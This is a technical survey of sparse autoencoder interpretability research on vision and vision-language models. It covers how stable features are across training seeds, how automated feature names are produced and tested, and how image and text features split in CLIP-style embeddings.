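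On Pythia-160M, a small language model, 42% of 32,768 features were shared between SAEs trained from different random seeds. On Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of about 131,000 features, 30% were shared. Adding more seeds matched more features, but slowly. With nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one of them still had no counterpart in the other eight. Longer training raised the overlap, and a larger dictionary or more active features per token lowered it.

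Many of the unshared features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a description of it predicted its activations well, but the feature matched to it in the other SAE was unrelated. So a feature can have a clear meaning and still not appear in another SAE. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE divides up the activations in a useful way rather than giving a complete list of what the model represents.

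Vision models have the same problem. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) trained TopK SAEs on DINOv2 four times with different seeds. After the best one-to-one matching, the average cosine similarity between decoder directions was only about 0.5. The paper interprets this, as a first approximation, as half the concepts returning and half being new, but the average would also be 0.5 if every feature matched only partially. In one example, the second most important feature for recognising rabbits had no good match in another run.

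As a remedy, Fel and colleagues proposed archetypal SAEs, which require every decoder direction to be a weighted average of real activations, and they reported much more stable dictionaries. In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) dispute that this constraint explains the stability, because the archetypal SAEs in Fel and colleagues' experiment all started with the same decoder directions, taken from a clustering of the data. When Brzozowski and Chung used random starting directions instead, in a test on the text-only model Pythia-160M, archetypal SAEs were less stable than ordinary TopK ones. After 50 million tokens, the average distance from a feature to its nearest counterpart in the other run was about 0.35 for archetypal SAEs and 0.17 for TopK ones, where 0 means an identical direction.

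They also found a flaw in the measurement that affects vision models. If a model's average activation is far from zero, all the directions computed from its activations point roughly the same way, so they look similar whatever they represent. The average cosine similarity between DINOv2's cluster centres was 0.298, but it dropped to about zero after the researchers subtracted the mean. The original finding that ordinary SAEs differ between runs still holds.

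Studies disagree on whether the type of SAE affects stability. Paulo and Belrose found TopK SAEs less stable than those with an L1 penalty. According to Brzozowski and Chung, who take no side, Song and colleagues found the reverse in the settings they chose. Brzozowski and Chung also report that Paulo and Belrose have suggested different rates of dead features as part of the explanation.

### Matching features by their effects

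Two features can point in the same direction and still be active on different parts of an image. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, therefore compared features by their effects on the encoder's output. He removed a feature's contribution from every token at one layer, ran the rest of the encoder and recorded how the output changed. Then he did the same with the feature's partner in an SAE trained from another seed. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change. For instance, a partner just passes if removing it changes the output in the same direction but half as much.

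Li trained five SAEs in each of three settings, using two encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP (a contrastive encoder similar to CLIP). He sampled 128 features from each SAE and tested each one against its partner in each of the other four, which gave 2,560 pairs per setting.

| Encoder and layer | Features in the dictionary | Active features per token | Pairs that pass | Features that pass with all four partners |
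|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 552 | 12% | 50 of 640 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 223 | 41% | 211 of 640 |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 76 | 70% | 368 of 640 |

When Li shuffled the partners at random, no pair passed, so the matches that passed were not due to chance. A pair needed similar directions to pass, but that was not enough. At DINOv2's layer 6, 208 of the 512 pairs whose encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity above 0.7 still failed.

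The spread from 12% to 70% shows that the instability of SAEs on vision models varies between settings. The sparsest SAEs were the most stable and the densest were the least stable, as in the text-only results, but the settings also differ in layer, encoder and dictionary size. The 12% may be unusually low, because an SAE with 552 active features per token is hardly sparse and Li trained on only 4,000 photographs.

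In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report, apparently for language models, that stable features carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while unstable features have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare surface forms. They argue that unstable features are more than noise, because groups of them span a small subspace that recurs in every run, although each SAE divides it differently.

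Li's data offer only limited support for that idea in vision. If two SAEs divided the same content differently, a combination of features from the second should be able to replace one feature from the first. Li fitted weighted combinations of all the second SAE's features, but the number of passing pairs at DINOv2's layer 6 rose only from 304 to 345. Both results can be right, because features can span the same subspace and still activate on different tokens. However, a subspace that recurs across SAEs is little help to a user who wants to edit one feature.

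Whether a feature reappears in another SAE matters more for some uses than others. Someone searching for photographs of whales can use any feature that finds them, even if no other SAE has it. But a claim that a model does or doesn't represent whales should not rest on a single SAE training run.

### Random networks and random directions

Interpretable features might also reflect the data more than the model. Even an untrained network with random weights tends to turn similar inputs into similar activations, which an SAE could group into tidy features. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe text-only experiments by Heap and colleagues in which SAEs on randomised language models had average interpretability scores similar to those of SAEs on trained models in several settings. Such scores can't establish that a feature reflects something the model learned.

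The equivalent control for the MonoSemanticity score would be an SAE on an untrained CLIP, but Pach and colleagues compared their features only with the trained model's neurons. With 3,072 features on the final embedding, the score averages 0.23, compared with about 0.05 for features at layer 11, halfway through the encoder. A score that measured only the resemblance already present in the pixels would probably not increase so much in the later layers, so the increase is some indirect evidence that the score measures more than that.

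In vision, Olson and colleagues used a different control, random directions in a trained model. They counted the units in DINOv2 whose coverage of a WordNet category exceeded 0.99, and found 479 among 491,520 SAE features, 6 among the same number of random vectors and none among 61,440 neurons. The SAE clearly captures something that random directions do not, but only about one in a thousand of its features met the threshold.

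Li trained SAEs with fixed random decoder directions, so only the encoder and biases could learn. None of the 3,200 pairs he tested with them in each setting passed. These SAEs still explained 81% to 89% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% to 95% for ordinary SAEs, but they used two to five times as many active features to do so. An SAE can therefore explain most of the variance even when its dictionary directions are meaningless.

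### Splitting and absorption

A concept may have no single feature. In feature splitting, a general feature in a small dictionary is replaced by several specialised ones in a larger dictionary. For example, "dog" might become "dog on grass", "dog's face" and "dog in snow". Each is monosemantic, but none stands for dogs in general. According to Li, Mencattini and colleagues recently found that visual concepts split in this way, and they attribute the splitting to SAEs' built-in assumption that features are independent of one another.

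In absorption, which is harder to notice, a general feature remains but doesn't activate in some cases that a more specific feature covers. In the standard example, which comes from text, a feature for words that start with L fails to activate on "lion" because a "lion" feature already includes that information.

The sparsity penalty encourages this, just as it favoured a single "dog with ball" feature over separate ones for the dog and the ball. A "dalmatian" feature can by itself reconstruct a photograph of a dalmatian, with a smaller L1 penalty than "dog" and "black spots" together. Training therefore favours switching "dog" off for dalmatians, and the feature ends up meaning "dog, unless it is a dalmatian". Nested dictionaries should make this less likely, because their first features have to reconstruct the input without the specialised ones.

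The MonoSemanticity score cannot detect feature splitting or absorption, and both may raise it. Splitting produces narrower features, each activated by more similar images. After absorption, every image that activates the "dog" feature still shows a dog, but the feature no longer activates on dalmatians, so the images may look more alike than before. A test is still needed for images on which a feature should be active but isn't.

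Overlap between features' top images doesn't show whether each feature stands for one thing. Pach and colleagues compared the 16 images that most strongly activate each of 12,278 features and found that only about 0.02% of feature pairs had any image in common. They take this as confirmation that the features represent different concepts, but features for "dog on grass" and "dog in snow" would also have no images in common, even though both involve dogs.

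It is still unclear how common absorption is in vision-language models. Paulo and Belrose found none in their text-only SAEs, but they caution that researchers had developed the available test mostly for SAEs on the residual stream, while theirs were on another part of the network. Where absorption occurs, a concept can be present even when its feature is inactive, as Lamsiyah and colleagues point out. For example, using the "dog" feature to remove every dog from a set of training images would leave the dalmatians in.

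## How features are named and how the names are tested

An SAE identifies its features only by number, so someone has to work out what each feature responds to and name it. In one SAE for LLaVA-NeXT, for example, feature 607 responds to French fries. That SAE has 131,072 features, too many to name by hand, so researchers have other models write the names and then need a way to check how good they are.

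### Three claims in one name

Someone who calls a feature "dog" may be making any of three claims. The activation claim is that dogs activate the feature. The exclusivity claim is that nothing else does. The causal claim is that the feature makes the model act as though a dog were there, for instance by mentioning one in its answer.

Suppose a test set has 1,000 photographs of dogs and 10,000 of other things, and a feature named "dog" is active on 300 of the dog photographs and 100 of the others. Dogs make up 75% of the photographs that activate the feature, and the five that activate it most strongly may well all show dogs, but it is inactive on 70% of the dog photographs. Neither percentage shows whether the feature affects the model's output.

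Now suppose the five strongest images all show greyhounds running. "Dog", "greyhound" and "running" fit them equally well, and more images of the same kind won't help. Three other photographs would separate the names:

| Photograph | If the feature means "dog" | If it means "greyhound" | If it means "running" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleeping greyhound | on | on | off |
| Running beagle | on | off | on |
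| Galloping horse | off | off | on |

If none of the three activates the feature, it may respond only to running greyhounds, or it may be a dog feature with gaps left by absorption. Showing that a feature responds only to dogs is even harder, because tests with wolves, foxes and toy dogs may miss something else that activates it. A feature's effect can also be broader than what activates it, as it was for the golden retriever feature in LLaVA.

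### Naming from the strongest images

Zhang, Shen and colleagues, in *Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models*, set out what has become the standard procedure:

1. Train a TopK SAE on the 25th layer of LLaVA-NeXT-8B's language model, with 256 active features per token. The training data are the roughly 779,000 examples used to fine-tune LLaVA-NeXT itself.
2. Run 46,684 images through the model and average each feature's activation over the 576 visual tokens of each image. Keep the five images with the highest average.
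3. Black out the parts of those images where the feature is weak.
4. Give the masked images to LLaVA-OV-72B, a related model with nine times as many parameters, and ask for a common pattern. It may reply that it can't find one.
5. Have a small language model shorten the answer, for example from a sentence about train tracks to "Train tracks".

The averaging in step 2 favours large things. A bird that activates a feature at 10 on five tokens gives an average of 0.09 over the image, while a sky that activates it at 1 on 300 tokens gives 0.52.

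To score a name, Zhang and colleagues used GroundingDINO-SAM, a tool that outlines whatever a phrase describes. They then computed the intersection over union (IoU) of the outlined region and the region where the feature was active, which is the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover together. For example, if a feature is active on 40 patches and the outline covers 60, with 20 in common, the IoU is 20/80, or 0.25. They also used CLIP to measure how well the name matched the images.

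For a sample of 5,000 features, the average IoU was 0.20, compared with 0.005 for randomly chosen images, and the CLIP score was 23.6, compared with 18.2. Names of materials had the highest IoU (0.39) and names of colours the lowest (0.10). A name can be accurate despite a low IoU. For example, one feature named for written words scored 0.10, but Zhang and colleagues considered the name accurate.

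OpenAI's GPT-4o and human experts also checked whether names fitted the highlighted regions. GPT-4o gave a consistency score of 0.89 on 600 names, and the experts gave 0.75 on 60. Their scores were nearly equal for objects (0.84 and 0.85), but GPT-4o's were much higher for parts of objects (0.90 against 0.60) and colours (0.92 against 0.60).

These scores support only a weak form of the activation claim, because Zhang and colleagues computed IoU on the same five images that produced the name. On five images of running greyhounds, "dog" and "greyhound" would produce almost the same outline and so almost the same IoU. The scores also don't measure the feature's weaker activations or whether it stays off in other images. The 0.005 baseline is easy to beat, since a sparse feature is probably off in most random images, leaving no active region for an outline to overlap.

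There is weaker evidence that features affect the model's output in the way their names suggest. Zhang and colleagues took 100 features named after objects, set each to a high activation while the model received a plain white image, and asked the model what the image showed. Only 11 of the 100 changed the answer. Perhaps some of the others need a different prompt or a real image to have an effect, but there is no evidence yet that their names describe what they do. In another trial, raising the activation of a feature named for people eating produced a story about a man greedy for money. The researchers think this suggests the feature covers a wider concept, though a single story is weak evidence.

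### Naming from a blank image

Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, use a white image to produce the name in the first place. They feed it to a vision-language model and, at one layer of the image encoder, add the feature's decoder direction to every token:

h′ = h + αd

The altered tokens pass through the rest of the encoder to the language model. The researchers tell the model that the image highlights some element and ask for a one-sentence description. They chose the strength α on a validation set of 500 features. The method needs no collection of images, and the name describes an effect of the feature.

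They tried it on Google's Gemma 3 and InternVL3-14B, using SAEs with 8,192 features. For comparison, they named each feature from the five images that activate it most strongly, and again with a hybrid method that steers the encoder while it processes those images.

Their most informative test starts from the name. An image generator draws pictures of whatever the name describes, and the researchers check whether these pictures activate the feature. The score, AUROC, is the probability that a generated picture activates the feature more than a random ImageNet photograph does, so 0.5 is chance. These are the results when the explaining model saw the strongest images with a heatmap of the feature's activation on top:

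| Source of the name | Gemma 3, middle layer | Gemma 3, later layer | InternVL3, middle layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank image | 0.675 | 0.773 | 0.655 |
| Five strongest images | 0.791 | 0.857 | 0.775 |
| Both | 0.838 | 0.908 | 0.833 |

Blank images alone gave worse names than top images, and combining the two gave the best names. Larger language models wrote better names from blank images, with steady gains from 4 to 12 to 27 billion parameters. When the two methods independently produced similar names for a feature, the name from top images tended to score higher on generated pictures, so each method can be used to check the other.

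This is a better test of the activation claim than overlap on the original five images, but it doesn't penalize names that are too narrow. If a feature responds to all dogs and its name is "running greyhound", every generated picture will activate it and the name will score almost perfectly. Random photographs are also easy negatives, since few of them contain similar animals such as foxes or wolves.

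A control experiment by Ferrando and colleagues casts doubt on IoU. For each of 1,000 features, they replaced the feature's direction with a random one of the same length and scored the resulting name as if it belonged to the original feature. AUROC fell from 0.691 to 0.439, slightly below chance, as it should for a wrong name. IoU fell only from 0.204 to 0.149, so wrong names scored almost three quarters as high as real ones. The CLIP score barely changed, from 0.186 to 0.179. Zhang and colleagues' average IoU of 0.20 looks much less impressive compared with 0.149 than with 0.005, although they used different models and images.

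The blank image has a clear advantage when something else often appears next to the concept. For one feature, naming from top images gave a bird perched on a branch, while naming from the blank image gave intertwining branches with berries. To find more cases, Ferrando and colleagues took the 300 features for which the two methods differed most in IoU. With heatmaps, naming from top images wrongly gave a background feature an animal name in 125 of these cases in each model. With everything else blacked out, this happened in 23 cases in Gemma 3 and 19 in InternVL3. With heatmaps, the hybrid made the error almost as often as top images alone, in 116 cases in Gemma 3 and 117 in InternVL3. Because these 300 features are extreme cases, the counts don't show how common the error is overall.

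Names from blank images also captured low-level properties. Ferrando and colleagues searched the names given to features of SigLIP, the image encoder in Gemma 3, and found apparent features for depth and perspective, which earlier work had described as unique to DINOv2. They call this evidence anecdotal.

### Naming from reconstructed images

A bird and a branch occupy different patches, so a mask can at least help to separate them. It can't separate the colour of a feather from its texture, or a greyhound's breed from its motion. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, address this by making the effect of a feature visible. They change its activation in a real photograph and use a decoder network to turn the encoder's patch tokens back into an image. Each token h becomes

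h′ = h + (γ − 1)zd

where z is the feature's activation and d its decoder direction. With γ = 0 the feature's contribution disappears, with γ = 1 nothing changes, and with γ = 4 it is four times as large. Keeping the original token avoids the SAE's reconstruction error. The change applies only to the patches that hold at least 80% of the feature's total activation.

In one example, the images that activated a feature most strongly seemed to show that it represented pale tail feathers, but it could also have represented the tail's position or birds in flight. When the researchers increased the feature's activation, the tail turned bright white, which suggests that the feature represents colour.

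The decoder can't read the CLS token, so for features of that token, Gu and colleagues use gradients to find the patch features that influence them most and change those together. Raising one such feature turned a bird's neck gradually from brown to grey with black spots.

To test the explanations, they used pairs of new photographs that look very similar to the encoder but differ sharply in the feature's activation. An evaluator, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra, had to pick the photograph with the higher activation. Each setting had 1,000 features with five pairs each, and guessing would score 50%. These are the accuracies for DINOv3 on NABirds, a set of bird photographs, and on ImageNet:

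| Evidence given to the evaluator | NABirds | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| One-sentence name | 62.8% | 74.1% |
| Strongest images | 66.3% | 74.7% |
| Strongest images and reconstructions | 68.2% | 71.4% |
| Strongest and weakest images | 73.0% | 76.9% |
| All three kinds of image | 74.8% | 76.2% |

In all eight combinations of encoder and dataset, adding images on which the feature is weak raised accuracy by 1.7 to 6.9 points. Adding reconstructions then raised it by a further 0.4 to 1.8 points in seven combinations and lowered it by 0.7 points in the eighth. The larger gain therefore came from the weak-activation images, and using them requires no new tools.

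For written names, the reconstructions mattered even less. On a smaller sample of 200 bird features, names based on the strongest and weakest images gave 67.3% accuracy, and names that also drew on reconstructions gave 67.1%. The evaluator reached 72.9% when given the images themselves instead of a sentence. A one-sentence name apparently leaves out much of what distinguishes a feature.

The same sample gives another reason to doubt the older scores. As the evidence improved, the evaluator's accuracy with images rose from 63.4% to 72.9%, but the IoU of the corresponding names stayed between 0.232 and 0.248, and their CLIP score stayed between 0.202 and 0.204.

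Look-alike pairs test exclusivity better than random photographs do because the wrong image closely resembles the right one. For example, pairing a running greyhound with a running whippet would expose a name that was too broad. However, the test covers only the look-alikes in the dataset.

The reconstructed images are limited evidence for the causal claim. Gu and colleagues fed them back into the encoder and found that the feature had changed as intended in 64.4% of cases for patch-token features and 87.0% for CLS-token features. In the remaining cases, the image didn't carry the change it was meant to show. Even a faithful image shows only how the feature affects this decoder's output, and a language model that receives the same tokens may use them differently.

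### Names that hold at only one strength

Blank-image naming depends on a chosen steering strength. In the text-only study *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) show why one strength may not be enough. They steer a language model at several strengths, using a feature alone, several features together, and random directions that disturb the activations by a similar amount.

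Their main example is a feature of Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. The feature's label, "AI self-disclaimer", came from the texts that activated it most and refers to phrases such as "I don't have personal thoughts". Without steering, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained a disclaimer. If the feature caused disclaimers, strengthening it should have kept that share high, but the share fell to 34.4% at a steering strength of +500 and to zero at +1,000. At +500, the model began to write in the voice of a contemplative philosopher.

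Part of this effect is damage to the text. At +500, only 12 of 96 answers were free of repeated phrases and had a normal range of vocabulary, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. The usual automatic check for broken output, which looks for loops and very short answers, flagged none of the 96 steered answers.

Subtracting a similar feature in Gemma-2-2B, at a strength of 200, gave a cleaner result. The share of answers with disclaimers fell from 97.2% to 61.1%, which fits the feature's label. But the share written in a collective "we" voice rose from 5.6% to 100%, and the text stayed as varied as before. The label is correct but incomplete, because it describes when the feature is active and its effect on disclaimers but not its effect on voice.

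Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen don't estimate how many labels have this problem. They screened 50 Qwen features and found no further convincing case, but Qwen's text was already repetitive at the strengths that changed its style.

They also found effects that could not be predicted from any single feature's name. Suppressing any one of three Qwen features left recipes and tyre-changing instructions intact. When they suppressed all three, some recipes kept their layout but were filled with invented codes. Such filler appeared in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random directions that disturbed the activations about as much.

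Nobody has shown that visual features behave the same way. But a name obtained from a blank image describes one direction's effect at only one strength, so it would be worth repeating the description at several other strengths.

### When the explainer makes the same mistakes

Zhang and colleagues use one LLaVA model to explain another's features, and Ferrando and colleagues name features with the same model whose encoder they study. If such a model can't distinguish huskies from wolves, it may have one feature for both and also call every husky in the top images a wolf. The name would then make the feature seem more specific than it is. An automated judge trained on similar data might accept that name, and GPT-4o did accept more names than the human experts did.

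The explainer can also add content that doesn't come from the feature. When given the blank-image prompt without steering, the 4- and 12-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3 correctly described a white image, but the 27-billion-parameter version, which wrote the names in the main comparison, described a "stylized depiction of a bird in flight". Random directions scored poorly, so such inventions can't explain the overall results, but a feature this method names "bird" is worth rechecking.

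Agreement between explainers is weak evidence that a label is right if the explainers are copies of one model. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen gave texts generated by steering the disclaimer feature to two runs of Claude Opus 4.7. Both runs gave the same label, "introspective philosophical contemplation framing applied indiscriminately to any topic". The steered texts included recipes and explanations of car engines, while the unsteered texts used for comparison all answered introspective questions, so the words "any topic" may partly describe the choice of prompts.

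Measured activations are a better check because they come from the SAE, not from the explainer's opinion. They can be measured on generated pictures, but the image generator may introduce biases, such as putting wolves in snow. Photographs labelled by people avoid that problem. For the dog feature, they would show sleeping greyhounds, running beagles, horses and wolves, and would be chosen before anyone looks at the activations. This is impractical for all 131,072 features but feasible for the few on which a conclusion depends.

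## Whether image and text embeddings share features

A cross-modal feature is active for the same concept in both images and text. CLIP's final embedding places photographs close to their captions, but an SAE trained on it often learns one feature for dogs in photographs and another for dogs in captions. So a feature named "dog" because of the photographs that activate it may not respond to the word "dog".

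### Why two features can be cheaper than one

CLIP can match photographs to captions even though its image vectors and text vectors stay apart. *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces* (Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes the two sets of vectors as forming separate cones, a separation known as the modality gap. In both CLIP and SigLIP, two images or two texts are on average closer to each other than an image is to a text.

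A small example shows what the gap does to an SAE. Suppose an embedding has only two coordinates. The first measures how much the input is about dogs, and the second is positive for images and negative for text. A photograph of a dog is (0.8, 0.6) and the caption "a dog" is (0.8, −0.6). An SAE with one active feature per input could represent them in two ways:

| Decoder directions | Photograph becomes | Caption becomes | Squared error for each |
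|---|---|---|---|
| One shared: (1, 0) | (0.8, 0) | (0.8, 0) | 0.36 |
| Two separate: (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 |

Whether an SAE learns one dog feature for both images and text or a separate one for each, every input activates one feature, so sparsity doesn't favour sharing. If the SAE has a spare dictionary entry, training will favour two dog features.

With two active features per input, an SAE can also reconstruct the embeddings exactly by adding a shared "dog" feature, (1, 0), to either an "image" feature, (0, 1), or a "text" feature, (0, −1). For 1,000 concepts, this needs 1,002 dictionary entries instead of 2,000. But it doubles the number of active features, which usually limits SAEs more than the number of entries does.

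Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this result in *Same Concept, Different Directions*. They assume that a photograph and its caption contain the same concepts at the same strengths, but each concept has one direction for images and another for text. When concepts are rare enough, an SAE with at least twice as many features as concepts gets the lowest reconstruction error by giving every concept two features. A smaller dictionary has to merge some directions, and it tends to merge those separated by the smallest angles. Those might be the image directions for dogs and wolves, so shrinking the dictionary does not reliably merge a concept's image and text directions.

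Measurements by Lee and colleagues suggest that the gap between image and text embeddings is more than a constant offset, so subtracting the average image vector from every image and the average text vector from every text would not fully close it. They trained separate SAEs on image and text embeddings from four contrastive encoders, including CLIP and SigLIP2. Each SAE had its own biases, which can absorb a constant offset. They then looked for image and text features that were active on the same image-caption pairs and measured the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between the features' decoder directions. Even when the activations had a correlation of 0.8 or more, the distances centred on a value clearly above zero. For two features that both responded to baseball, the distance was 0.42.

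Some of that distance may come from the SAEs rather than CLIP, because two SAEs trained on the same data with different random seeds also learn different directions. Matching two image SAEs in the same way would show how much of the 0.42 comes from retraining alone.

### How large the split is

Papadimitriou and colleagues measure the split with a modality score:

modality score = average activation on images / (average activation on images + average activation on text)

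A feature whose activation averages 0.3 on images and 0.1 on captions scores 0.75. The researchers trained SAEs on CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2 embeddings of COCO, a set of captioned photographs. For all four models, the scores were concentrated near 0 and 1, with some around 0.5. When the researchers weighted each feature by its average activation, almost all the weight was at the two extremes.

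The split between image and text features is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. On SigLIP2, dictionaries of 4,096 features trained from different seeds had an average similarity of 0.16, but the 512 most active features, which account for about 99% of all activation, had a similarity of 0.92. Rare features, such as one for yaks, caused most of the instability. Varying the training data from five images per text to five texts per image changed the number of image and text features, but the most active features stayed much the same.

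A different way of counting makes the split look much smaller. Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing Multimodal Embedding Spaces with Group-Sparse Autoencoders*, recorded whether each feature activated for at least one image and at least one text among 10,000 pairs. These are their counts for ordinary TopK SAEs (CC3M is another set of captioned images):

| Encoder and data | Images only | Text only | Both | Neither |
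|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, COCO | 2,118 | 652 | 5,364 | 58 |
| SigLIP2, CC3M | 1,590 | 2,234 | 3,206 | 5,258 |
| AIMv2, CC3M | 232 | 231 | 2,152 | 9,673 |

Of the features that activated at all, 66%, 46% and 82% activated on both images and text. This is compatible with the modality scores, because a feature that is active on 3,000 photographs and one caption counts as "both" but has a modality score close to 1.

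A feature that activates for both images and text may represent a different concept in each. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* tests this on the residual stream of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a multimodal language model, by having other models describe the images and the texts that activate each feature. At layer 5, 77% of an ordinary SAE's interpretable features had both an image description and a text description, but the two descriptions agreed for only 29% of these. One feature from another SAE in the study responds to pugs in images and to the word "umpire" in text.

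*Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) mainly examines individual coordinates of CLIP's embedding rather than SAE features. For each image-caption pair, the researchers divided the size of a coordinate in the image vector by the sum of its sizes in the image and text vectors, and averaged this share over 10,000 pairs. They called a coordinate image-dominant if its average was more than one standard deviation above the mean across all coordinates, text-dominant if it was more than one below, and cross-modal otherwise.

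The paper describes most coordinates as cross-modal, but its main test lists only 44 cross-modal coordinates, against 426 image-dominant and 554 text-dominant ones. The stated cut-offs cannot produce these counts, because with so many coordinates beyond one standard deviation, and so unevenly divided, the standard deviation would have to be larger. Removing the image-dominant coordinates lowered accuracy on an image classification task from 77.6% to 75.0%, but removing the same number at random lowered it to 75.7%, so choosing coordinates by label made little difference.

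Yan and colleagues' examples suggest that not every split should be treated as a failure. One image-dominant coordinate responds to repeated patterns, and a text-dominant one responds to strong emotional wording. Captions rarely mention the textures in photographs, and their tone may have no visual counterpart, so an SAE should have some single-modality features. A split is a problem when the concept, such as "dog", is common in both images and text.

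### Single-modality features with related directions

Papadimitriou and colleagues argue that features can help connect images and text even if they activate almost only for one of the two. They tested how well each feature's direction separates image vectors from text vectors. Many of these single-modality features, especially in CLIP and AIMv2, had an accuracy close to 50%, which means their directions carry almost no information about modality.

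They attribute this to the SAE's selection step, which can turn a small difference in scores into a feature that activates for only one modality. Suppose the direction (1, 0) from the earlier example, which ignores the modality coordinate, scores 0.8 on photographs of dogs and 0.7 on captions about dogs. If a feature needs a score of at least 0.75 to be selected, this one will activate only for the photographs.

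To find image features and text features that work together, the researchers define a bridge score. For an image feature i and a text feature j, it is

Bᵢⱼ = average of (zᵢ on the image × zⱼ on its caption) × cosine of the angle between dᵢ and dⱼ

where the average runs over matching pairs. In the two-coordinate example, the separate dog features both have an activation of 1, and the cosine between their directions is 0.28. If one pair in ten is about dogs, the score is 0.1 × 0.28 = 0.028. In the real models, the image feature for surfboards is linked to a whole cluster of text features for related descriptions.

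This explains how CLIP can match photographs to captions despite the split. The bridge scores, added up over all pairs of features, equal the average similarity between reconstructed images and their reconstructed captions. So the angles between features preserve the similarity that CLIP relies on, even if no feature is active for both inputs. Lee and colleagues' distance of 0.42 is also consistent with a real connection, because two random directions in a space of several hundred dimensions would have a distance close to 1.

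Much of the reconstruction still depends on features tied to modality, because the features that separate images from text almost perfectly are generally among the most active. The bridge score also rewards frequent activity, so two features that are active on nearly everything could score highly without sharing a specific meaning. A bridge is less convenient for editing than a shared feature, since switching off the image feature for dogs leaves the corresponding text feature unchanged.

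### Making matching pairs use the same features

Kaushik and colleagues change the SAE's training so that sharing pays. Their group-sparse autoencoder receives an image embedding x and its caption's embedding y together. Writing z for the image's activations and w for the caption's, the loss is

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ Σᵢ √(zᵢ² + wᵢ²)

The last term is smaller when the image and the caption use the same features. In the two-coordinate example, separate features with activations of 1 give a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A shared feature with activations of 0.8 gives √(0.64 + 0.64) = 1.13, but it adds a reconstruction error of 0.36 for each input, or 0.72 in total. At λ = 0.5, separate features have the lower total loss, at 1.00 against 1.29. At λ = 1, the shared feature has the lower loss, at 1.85 against 2.00. When λ is above about 1.13, setting all activations to zero gives the lowest loss.

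Lee and colleagues derive these three stages for the general case. Merging two unit directions whose cosine is ρ adds a squared error of (1 − ρ)/2 per input when the activation is 1, so the penalty increases agreement but worsens reconstruction. The values of λ at which the stages change depend on the size of the activations, so the example's values don't apply to real SAEs. Kaushik and colleagues used λ = 0.05 for SAEs on CLIP.

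The autoencoder also subtracts one trained vector from image embeddings and a different one from text embeddings, which can remove the constant part of the gap between them. At each training step, the full version ignores a random 20% of the features before TopK selects from the rest, which gives otherwise dead features a chance to activate. It ignores the same features for an image and its caption, so TopK selects from the same set for both.

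Kaushik and colleagues also prove that any fully split dictionary can be turned into one in which matching pairs share features, provided the similarity between the two embeddings in each pair is above some positive minimum. However, the proof adds a dictionary entry for every pair, so it shows that such a dictionary exists for a given dataset, but not that a dictionary of ordinary size could represent unseen pairs equally well.

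The most informative test classifies photographs by comparing them with class names, as CLIP does, but using only SAE activations. With a completely split dictionary, all these similarities would be zero. These are the accuracies for CLIP with 8,192 features, 32 of them active:

| Vectors compared | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK SAE activations | 65.7% | 41.8% | 30.3% |
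| With the group penalty | 80.8% | 52.6% | 35.4% |
| With the group penalty and masking | 84.2% | 55.4% | 37.3% |
| CLIP's own embeddings | 91.6% | 68.7% | 68.6% |

The ordinary SAE's 30.3% accuracy on ImageNet is far above the 0.1% expected from guessing, so its dictionary is not completely split. The remedy recovers less than a fifth of the ImageNet accuracy lost by switching from embeddings to activations. The benefit was smaller on SigLIP2, where ImageNet accuracy rose from 45.1% to 48.1% but CIFAR-10 accuracy fell from 91.8% to 90.6%.

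The number of features active for both images and text also rose, for different reasons in different settings. On SigLIP2 it rose from 3,206 to 6,972, but single-modality features fell by only 383. Most of the increase matches a fall in dead features, those that activated for neither. On CLIP with COCO, almost no features were dead at the start, and image-only features fell from 2,118 to 603, which looks much more like single-modality features merging.

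Shared features are also easier to name from a word list. A common method names each feature with the word or phrase whose CLIP text vector is closest to its decoder direction, but the modality gap can make these names misleading for image features. Kaushik and colleagues used this method to explain a classifier that detects blonde hair. The ordinary SAE's leading features had names such as "cactus" and "heron", while those of the group-sparse version included "blond girl" and "blonde woman", which suggested that the classifier was relying on gender.

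### One concept with two directions

An image SAE and a text SAE can share a feature even if its decoder direction differs between them. Lee and colleagues train one SAE on images and another on text, then pair their features to maximize the total correlation between paired features' activations on matching inputs. The pairing only renumbers the text features, so it doesn't affect reconstruction.

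They compared this method with a single shared SAE on CLIP embeddings with the same total number of parameters. Retrieval here means ranking an image's own COCO caption first, and classification means choosing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

| Method | Reconstruction error | Retrieval | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared SAE | 0.090 | 6.1% | 15.7% |
| Shared SAE with the group penalty | 0.105 | 7.1% | 26.6% |
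| Separate SAEs, not paired | 0.089 | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Separate SAEs, paired | 0.089 | 16.0% | 25.1% |

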